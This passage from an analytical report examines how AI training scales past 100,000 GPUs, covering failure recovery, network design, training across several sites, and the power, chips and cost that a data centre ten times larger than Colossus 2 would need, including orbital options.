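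If a training run on 500,000 GPUs failed every 3.6 minutes and took 10 minutes to restart, it would spend nearly all its time restarting. A run of that size needs chips that fail much less often, much faster restarts, or a way to continue without the failed part.

### Keeping the run going

When one copy of the model fails, Meta's new method lets the others continue. A failure stops 8,192 GPUs for about 10 minutes, but the other 90,112 resume training after a short pause. The repaired copy loads the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero in its first step, so all the copies end that step in the same state.

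Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises useful time from 44% to 80%, assuming a total pause of 3 minutes per failure:

Useful share = (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The paper prints 11/18, but only 11/12 gives 80%. That 80% is somewhat optimistic. In the full-scale test, the run paused for about 3 minutes when Meta shut down one copy and for another 100 seconds when the copy rejoined. With those pauses, the useful share would be about 72%. The 80% figure seems to rely on two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale, one of which prevents a 45-second delay caused by the equipment that smooths power swings.

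Meta did only one short test with 98,000 GPUs, so it couldn't measure the effect on a finished model. It measured that effect on 256 GPUs instead, with models that used 3 billion parameters per token. These models were about as good as those from ordinary training, even when three copies were missing for long periods.

Google has gone further by letting groups of chips train at their own pace. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated up to 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average:

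| Simulated chips | One group, full restart | One group that can shrink after a failure | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The percentages are the share of time the chips spend on useful work. That share is as high for 1.2 million chips split into eight groups as for one group of 150,000, because a failure affects only an eighth of the chips.

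Even the full-restart column looks much better than Meta's 44%, although 150,000 chips would have a failure every three and a half minutes. This is because Google assumed a restart takes tens of seconds, while Meta measured 10 minutes. The case for independent groups is convincing, but the exact percentages depend on restart times that nobody has shown at this scale.

*SPARe* (2026) proposes another method, in which groups of chips hold overlapping shares of the data and can take over each other's work. On a modelled cluster of 600,000 H100s, this approach shortened training by 40–50% compared with simpler methods. Choosing between such methods is difficult because, as *FailBench* (2026) points out, no published study had compared them on the same cluster with the same failures.

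### Networks for more than 100,000 GPUs

A network switch has a limited number of ports, so a large cluster needs several layers of switches. If each switch has *k* ports, a network can connect at most *k*² ÷ 2 devices at full speed with two layers, and *k*³ ÷ 4 with three. A fast switch today has 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second each, which allows 2,048 GPUs with two layers and 65,536 with three.

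OpenAI and Microsoft instead split each GPU's connection into eight links of 100 gigabits per second. The same switch then has 512 ports, and two layers of switches can connect 131,072 GPUs. In *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) calculate that this design needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network. Messages also pass through fewer switches, which reduces delay.

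The network uses a new communication protocol, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC). Older systems usually send each transfer along one path, so two transfers can collide on the same link and hold up the entire job. MRC spreads the pieces of a transfer over hundreds of paths. If a piece gets lost, the sender resends it and stops using that path until tests show it works again. Switching paths takes microseconds, while a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds to find a new route, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026).

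During one training job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part interrupted four links several times within a minute. The job slowed by about 25% for that minute and then recovered. In a job on 75,000 GPUs, engineers rebooted four switches without stopping the training. But a job still stops if the optical part in a GPU's own network card fails, because all of its links go down.

Araujo and colleagues work for companies that built or use MRC, and they compared it with the older method only on small test systems. But their examples come from real training jobs, which are stronger evidence than simulations. MRC's effect on total failures may be modest, because switches and cables caused only 5% of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, while faulty HBM caused 23%.

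### Training across several sites

Training across two sites needs a fast connection between them, but the distance matters less than one might expect. Suppose that each site holds complete copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model. The sites first add up their own gradients, so each has to send the other 2 trillion numbers per step, or 4 terabytes at two bytes each. If the transfer can take the whole of a 20-second step:

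Connection needed = 4 terabytes ÷ 20 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second in each direction

If the sites can overlap the transfer with only a tenth of the step, they need 16 terabits per second. Either connection would be very large by normal standards, but companies can get it with enough optical fibre.

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre. That delay hardly affects an exchange that happens once every 20 seconds, but it would make tensor parallelism impractically slow, because the chips would have to wait at least 5 milliseconds hundreds of times per step. Even a few kilometres matter for the traffic most sensitive to delay. Two kilometres of fibre add about 10 microseconds, longer than the 5 to 7 microseconds that Araujo and colleagues measured for a whole message within a cluster. Oracle says it places the GPUs of its largest systems within a two-kilometre radius,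 according to w.media's *Oracle unveils one of the largest AI supercomputers in cloud*.

A method called DiLoCo needs much less data between sites because they exchange results less often:

1. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different text for a number of steps.
2. It then sends the change in its parameters since the last exchange.
3. A central program combines the changes from all the sites and updates a shared version of the model.
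4. The sites continue from that version.

If the sites exchange results every 24 steps, the average traffic in the example falls from 1.6 terabits to 67 gigabits per second. Google's newer version sends one twenty-fourth of the model at every step, which keeps the traffic even, and doesn't wait for slow or failed sites. Douillard and colleagues report that it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

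However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which could make the final model worse. In Google's experiments, the effect was small. A model with 5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 69.8% on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1% after ordinary training, and was equally good on images. But the largest model in the experiments had 9 billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the biggest models in use.

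The method can also combine different generations of chips. In one test with two types of TPU, the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further differences in speed. When the system waited for every group, the chips were busy only 84% of the time. Google's method raised this to 100% without making the model noticeably worse, but only when the central program waited briefly for more groups before combining results. Without that wait, the average score on image tests fell from 38% to 26%. Such a method might have helped SpaceX with the mismatched chips at Colossus 1.

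Companies already use ordinary, synchronised training across data centres. Google did so for Gemini Ultra in 2023 and for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs (it didn't disclose how many groups) in more than one data centre. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,100 km apart, with a dedicated network for shared AI jobs, but it didn't give the size of any run across both. The largest published test across separate buildings is Meta's, which used four buildings close together. There is good evidence that training across distant sites works, but little evidence of how efficient it is with 100,000 chips or more.

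### Reinforcement learning and inference are easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can go into generating attempts at tasks. Each attempt needs only enough chips to run one copy of the model, often a single rack or less, and attempts don't depend on one another. A distant site can generate them if it receives updated parameters from time to time and sends back their text and scores.

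Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, and the main site sends out a new version every 10 minutes. That takes 27 gigabits per second, about a sixtieth of the connection in the earlier example. Sending back finished attempts, even at 10 million tokens a second, would add less than half a gigabit per second. If a generating site fails, the company loses some attempts, but the rest of the run continues. The main difficulty is that attempts from an old version of the model are less useful for improving the current one, so the sites can't wait too long between updates.

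Inference is easier still, because customers' requests are independent. A company can put complete copies of the model wherever it has chips and send each request to any copy. A data centre 1,100 km away adds about 11 milliseconds to the start of an answer, less than a leading model takes to generate one token.

A company that uses more of its chips for reinforcement learning and inference therefore has less need for one giant site. It may still prefer a giant site because one large power connection or construction project can be simpler to manage than ten small ones.

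### How many chips one run has used

The number of chips in one run has grown quickly, but companies rarely publish it:

| Date | Training job | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | a Google reinforcement learning system | 800 GPUs |
| 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s |
| published February 2026 | short Meta test | 98,304 H100s |
| published May 2026 | OpenAI pretraining job | 75,000 GPUs |
| released September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | more than 100,000 GPUs |

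The first two figures are from Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, which notes that Gemini Ultra used more chips than Llama 3.1, though Google gave no exact number.

OpenAI said Astra was its largest training run and used its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a similar number, which PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) mistakenly reports as a count of server racks. That many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, more than Nvidia will probably ship in 2026.

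Abilene had about 300,000 GPUs in its first six buildings by September, so Astra's run may have used only a third of them. But OpenAI probably trained the model some months earlier, when fewer buildings were open and the share would have been higher. It is also unclear whether all 100,000 GPUs worked together on pretraining or some generated attempts for reinforcement learning.

Astra's run used at least 250,000 H100-equivalents, counting each GPU as about 2.5, which is roughly a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity. Llama 3.1 used 16,384 H100s, also about a sixth of the capacity of the largest site in September 2024. On this limited evidence, the largest disclosed runs have grown about as fast as the largest sites.

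Some runs may have been larger. Salpekar and colleagues mention training on 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs for models after Llama 3, but their sources are a news site, a Meta announcement and an industry newsletter. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs does not necessarily run one job on all of them. In April 2026, Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). The site had about 220,000 chips that month, an average of about 31,000 per model. By late November, four companies shared the site, according to Epoch AI.

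Huang also said that 400,000 GPUs were due to come online for OpenAI's next models. That is about the number in Abilene's eight buildings. If OpenAI used them all for one synchronised run, and failures per GPU matched Meta's rate for 100,000 GPUs, the run would have a failure every four and a half minutes.

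## What a site ten times larger would need

A site with ten times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in late November 2026 would have 14.75 million H100-equivalents. It would need about 12.5 GW of IT power with today's chips, or about 6 GW with Nvidia's next generation. The largest sites under construction will have about a third of that computing capacity. The largest announced campus might exceed the full amount, but it won't be complete before 2032.

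### Power, chips and cost

The power depends on how much computing the chips do per kilowatt:

IT power = H100-equivalents ÷ H100-equivalents per kilowatt

The 12.5 GW figure assumes Colossus 2's efficiency of 1.18 H100-equivalents per kilowatt. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading systems' performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Two more years of improvement at that rate would lower the requirement to 6.9 GW.

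Rubin, the next Nvidia generation, should do slightly better than that. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* describes a seven-building site in Iowa that Meta may use. The first three buildings should hold about 202,000 B300s. The other four should add 1,741,000 H100-equivalents and 685 MW, and Epoch AI expects the site to have 196,800 Rubin chips. Each Rubin would therefore equal about 8.8 H100s and need 3.5 kW, so the tenfold site would need about 1.7 million Rubins.

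| Chips | H100-equivalents per kW | IT power | Facility power | Number of chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's, as at Colossus 2 | 1.18 | 12.5 GW | 17.4 GW | 5.8 million | $473 billion |
| Two years of average improvement | 2.13 | 6.9 GW | 9.7 GW | not specified | $264 billion |
| Rubin, as projected at Cedar Rapids | 2.54 | 5.8 GW | 8.1 GW | 1.7 million | $220 billion |

Facility power in the table is 1.4 times IT power, the ratio used earlier for Colossus 2. The costs use Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. Epoch AI's November 2025 figure of $44 billion was per gigawatt of server power. IT power is 1.14 times server power, so that figure converts to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close to the estimate used here.

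Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every generation of chips, because that cost has hardly changed. The recent jump in memory prices could make Rubin an exception. The estimate probably leaves out a dedicated power plant, which could add around $30 billion.

Extrapolating from the largest sites gives a similar estimate. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI found that the record for power has doubled every ten months. If both trends continued, the first site with 14.75 million H100-equivalents would open around November 2028 and need about 6.2 GW.

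All the chips sold through 2025 added up to 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and this one site would need 73% of that capacity. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the site's share would fall to 28% at the end of 2026, 11% at the end of 2027 and 4% at the end of 2028. Colossus 2 has about 3% now.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Except in the first row, the site uses Rubin chips.

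| Assumption | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per kilowatt | Colossus 2 today to Rubin | 12.5 to 5.8 GW of IT power |
| Colossus 2's present capacity | 1.3 times lower or higher | 4.5 to 7.5 GW of IT power |
| Cost per gigawatt | $38 billion to $50 billion | $220 billion to $290 billion |
| Ratio of facility to IT power | 1.2 to 1.4 | 7.0 to 8.1 GW of facility power |
| Year of completion | end of 2026 to end of 2028 | 28% to 4% of the world's stock |

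Computing per kilowatt matters most for both power and cost, and it depends partly on who designs the chips. Epoch AI projects that the last 14 buildings at New Carlisle, using Amazon's Trainium3 chips, will add 928,000 H100-equivalents and 888 MW. At that ratio, the tenfold site would need 14 GW. But the 888 MW figure comes from an air-quality permit and may include spare capacity.

### What companies are building

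None of the sites under construction comes close to 14.75 million H100-equivalents:

| Site | Projected H100-equivalents | Share of the tenfold site | IT power | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 5.24 million | 36% | 2,064 MW | end of 2029 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 5.10 million | 35% | 1,750 MW | end of 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.53 million | 31% | 2,263 MW | May 2028 |
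| Stargate Shackelford County, Texas | 4.2 million | 28% | about 1,400 MW | late 2028 |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 2.25 million | 15% | 1,133 MW | November 2027 |
| Goodnight, Texas | 2.01 million | 14% | 1,006 MW | October 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1.75 million | 12% | 1,925 MW | March 2028 |

The first three sites together would have 14.9 million H100-equivalents and 6.1 GW of IT power, and would cost $230 billion. These totals almost exactly match those of the tenfold site with Rubin chips, but are divided among three owners in three states. Both sets of figures depend on Epoch AI's assumptions about chips and costs, so the match doesn't independently confirm the calculation.

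The completion dates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that by May 2026 Microsoft had replaced its original plan for part of the site with a nine-building design. Those nine buildings make up four-fifths of the projected capacity, and Epoch AI estimates their completion dates by assuming an average build time of two years. In November 2025, Epoch AI had expected the whole site to be running by September 2027.

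Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* says the site will run on up to 2.45 GW of gas-powered fuel cells, but the state land office has blocked the pipeline. At Cedar Rapids, a company linked to the developer has asked for 616 MW of grid power, enough for the first three buildings but less than half of what all seven would need. The other four hold most of the computing capacity. Epoch AI ties both stages of Hyperion to the opening of gas plants.

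In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Goodnight and Cedar Rapids are the most likely to pass it then. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* dates the last four buildings at that site to October 2027, based on a regulatory filing, a tax agreement and the pace of construction at Abilene. But Colossus 2 is still growing. If it doubles as Musk expects, it would have nearly 3 million H100-equivalents, and neither site would overtake it.

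Epoch AI also expected the record to return to its trend around the start of 2028. Since its October cut to Cedar Rapids, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and the delay at Hyperion, the trend line has run well above anything visible:

| Date | Trend of 3.3-fold growth a year | Largest projected site |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 4.6 million | 2.3 million |
| May 2028 | 8.3 million | 4.5 million |
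| End of 2028 | 17.6 million | 5.1 million |

Growth from 1.475 million H100-equivalents in late 2026 to 5.1 million at the end of 2028 is about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the tenfold site would arrive in late 2030, two years later than on the trend. A fast builder not yet on Epoch AI's list could get there sooner, but it would have to start very soon to have 15 million H100-equivalents in one place by the end of 2028.

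### What companies have only proposed

Two proposals are much larger than any of the sites under construction:

| | OpenAI's campus in Ohio | SpaceX's Colossus 3 in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Announced size | at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure | up to 6 GW |
| Status | OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August 2026 | unapproved; county commission vote due on 9 December 2026 |
| First capacity | 800 MW in 2028 | no published date |
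| Completion | construction through 2032 | no published date |

*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SB Energy will own the Ohio campus, on the grounds of a former uranium plant, and plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. If the 10 GW covers cooling as well as computers, about 7 GW would be left for the computers, enough to run Rubin chips equivalent to 18 million H100s. The first 800 MW would support only about 2 million H100-equivalents. If SB Energy then added capacity at an even pace, the campus would reach 14.75 million H100-equivalents around 2031, or somewhat sooner with better chips.

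Nvidia has guaranteed the first 4.25 GW. It has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and nobody else takes it, including up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site. Those guarantees make the project more credible than an ordinary announcement, but they also leave Nvidia with much of the risk that nobody will want the chips it sells.

The Arizona plan is at a much earlier stage. The state's attorney general has asked the county to delay its vote, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). State environmental, water and geological agencies must also review the application, and the Arizona Corporation Commission would have to approve the electricity contracts. A local broadcaster reported that the site would run on gas turbines until the regional utility could generate 6 GW, but SpaceX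 hasn't confirmed this.

With the same overhead as in Ohio, a 6 GW site could power 4.3 GW of computers, or about 11 million H100-equivalents with Rubin chips. Press reports put the cost at $50 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt, construction for 4.3 GW of computers would cost $51 billion, so the reported cost probably excludes the chips, which would add about $110 billion.

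### The 2030 extrapolation, a year and a half later

Pilz and colleagues extended their 2019–2025 trends to 2030, starting from Colossus 1 in March 2025. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had passed every figure they gave for June 2027:

| | Extrapolated, June 2026 | Extrapolated, June 2027 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Extrapolated, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.475 million | 20 million |
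| Chips | 300,000 | 500,000 | about 584,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 600 MW | 1 GW | 1.25 GW, without cooling | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $25 billion | about $32 billion | $200 billion |

The extrapolation also implies that a typical chip in 2030 would have the computing power of 10 H100s. Rubin nearly reaches that, and Epoch AI expects it to be in working data centres in 2027. By March 2026, New Carlisle already had more chips than the extrapolation gives for June 2028, though they were slower.

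The figures for 2030 still look reasonable. 20 million H100-equivalents would take 2.3 million Rubin chips, 7.9 GW of IT power and $205 billion of hardware. The date is harder to judge, because the record would reach 20 million in early 2029 if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, but only in 2031 if it grew 1.8-fold. By the end of 2028, the largest projected site would be almost back on the trend line drawn by Pilz and colleagues, which is at roughly 4.9 million for that date. The lead over the trend that companies built up in 2026 may therefore be temporary.

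Pilz and colleagues thought a 2 GW system would likely be feasible in 2028, and Fairwater Wisconsin fits that estimate well. They doubted that a single site could get 9 GW by 2030. No project under construction is evidence against that view. Even the Ohio campus would be less than half built by then if construction proceeds at a steady pace.

### How much power AI will use in total

Epoch AI estimates that the 99 sites in its database have a combined facility power of 20.4 GW. If those sites have 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the rest is about as efficient, the world total is about 44 GW. Because that share is uncertain, the total could be anywhere from 26 to 68 GW.

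E&E News' *Trump-backed ‘Stargate’ project unveils plans for 5 AI sites* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that AI could use roughly 12% of US electricity by 2028. The laboratory's range of 6.7% to 12%, or an average of about 37 to 66 GW, covers all data centres, not just those used for AI.

US use may already be near the low end. If the country has 72% of the world's AI capacity and runs it at 70% on average, AI uses about 22 GW, or more than 4% of US electricity. That excludes ordinary data centres, which accounted for most of the 4.4% that all data centres used in 2023. A site ten times larger with Rubin chips would add another 1.1%.

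Carrying current growth forward to 2030 gives a number that is hard to believe. If the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and chips become 1.34 times as efficient, power needs almost double each year:

Facility power at the end of 2028 = 44 GW × (2.6 ÷ 1.34)² ≈ 170 GW

Facility power at the end of 2030 = 44 GW × (2.6 ÷ 1.34)⁴ ≈ 630 GW

At 70% average use, the 2030 figure is nearly 90% of the electricity US power plants generate today. Growth will very probably slow before then, or chip efficiency will have to improve much faster.

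### Which limit comes first

The ranking of the limits depends on whether a company wants one very large site or more computing capacity in any location. The table ranks them for the tenfold site and for the whole industry, assuming the industry's total capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year across many sites.

| Period | One tenfold site | Total capacity over many sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 1. electricity and construction time; 2. chips and memory; 3. money | 1. chips and memory; 2. electricity and construction time; 3. money |
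| 2030 | 1. electricity and construction time; 2. money; 3. chips and memory | 1. money; 2. chips and memory; 3. electricity and construction time |

Electricity would be the first constraint on building a single site this large before 2029. Colossus 2, the fastest-growing of the gigawatt sites, added about 1 GW of IT power in 13 months. At that pace, 5.8 GW would take more than six years. The site would need nearly 280 turbines like those in the Southaven plant, and the makers of large turbines have little left to sell before 2029.

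Chips would be less of an obstacle for that one site. Its Rubin chips would take about 320,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, based on Dylan Patel's estimate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. That is 18% of a year's output at the late-2025 rate. A large buyer could get that many wafers over two or three years by ordering early. Memory would be harder to get, since factories can't produce much more of it before 2028.

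Electricity is a less severe constraint for the industry as a whole than for a single site, because companies can look for a few hundred megawatts in many places. Every site still depends on the same memory and chip factories, so chips are the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Money is the main constraint by 2030, because sustaining this growth would require total spending several times the present $1 trillion a year. The 2030 ranking is the least certain because it depends on how much revenue AI brings in by then. Chips could easily rank first instead if ASML's suppliers expand slowly.

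This difference explains much of the disagreement among forecasters. Pilz and colleagues named power as the main constraint on the largest single system, while Patel named chips as the main constraint on the industry's total, so both can be right.

Networking limits how a company can use its chips more than it limits how many it can install. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, the tenfold site could do about 5 × 10^28 operations, above the level at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall noticeably. The site would probably spend much of its time running several jobs at once, and separate sites could run many of those jobs just as well.

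Pilz and colleagues expect the shortage of power to push companies towards training across several sites, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4.5. A company's total capacity would then be a better measure of what it can train than the capacity of its largest site. Epoch AI notes that clusters joining several campuses are still uncommon and that companies have demonstrated them only below the largest scale.

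In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that if training runs kept growing, the largest in late 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than either Cedar Rapids or Goodnight will have. It is also about ten times what GPT-6 Astra used, so the forecast may be too high. Either way, OpenAI is spreading its capacity across seven Stargate sites in the United States. Epoch AI thinks they could be complete by 2029, though it warns that money, equipment and local politics could delay them.

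### Computing in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the shortage of power on the ground by putting chips on satellites. Elon Musk has talked about launching 100 GW of computing a year. In a suitable orbit, solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time and collect about five times as much energy a year as panels in a desert. Satellites also don't need a grid connection, gas pipeline or county vote.

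In orbit, the tenfold site would need 5.8 GW of solar power. Sunlight there carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it would have to cover 17 square kilometres. All that power ends up as heat, which the site can only radiate away in a vacuum. A flat radiator at 57°C gives off about 1,200 watts per square metre from both sides combined, so the site would need almost 5 square kilometres of radiators, and more because they would also absorb heat from the Sun and Earth.

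None of this is impossible, but rockets would have to carry all of it into orbit. If panels, radiators and computers together weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, the tenfold site would weigh 58,000 tonnes and take 580 launches of 100 tonnes each. At that weight, Musk's 100 GW a year would take 10,000 launches a year, or 27 a day. The 10 kg figure is optimistic, since Nvidia's current 72-chip rack alone weighs about that much per kilowatt.

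Putting a data centre in orbit could save only a modest amount. Chips cost about the same wherever they run, and electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI data centre on the ground. The main saving would be the $12 billion per gigawatt for construction. At 10 kg per kilowatt and $1,200 per kilogram, launch alone would cost that much, before counting the satellites. Launches would have to be far cheaper for orbit to save money, though a company that can't get power on the ground at any price might accept a higher cost.

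Repairs would also be harder in orbit. At the failure rates Meta has reported, a site with 1.7 million chips would have roughly 500 to 1,300 interruptions a day. Technicians on the ground can replace a faulty server, but the operator of an orbital site would have to abandon it or launch another. Radiation also causes errors and wears out electronics. Chips on separate satellites would have to exchange results over laser links, which would make the kinds of training that need the most communication between chips much harder than in a building where cables connect them.

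Moving computing to orbit also wouldn't ease the chip shortage. Patel puts the limit on world production in 2030 at 200 GW of AI chips a year, and Musk's plan would take half of that. Orbital computing is therefore very unlikely to matter in 2027 or 2028, when chips and memory are the tightest limit on total capacity. If launches become cheap enough after that, inference would probably move first, because one satellite could hold a complete copy of a model and answer requests without waiting for other satellites.
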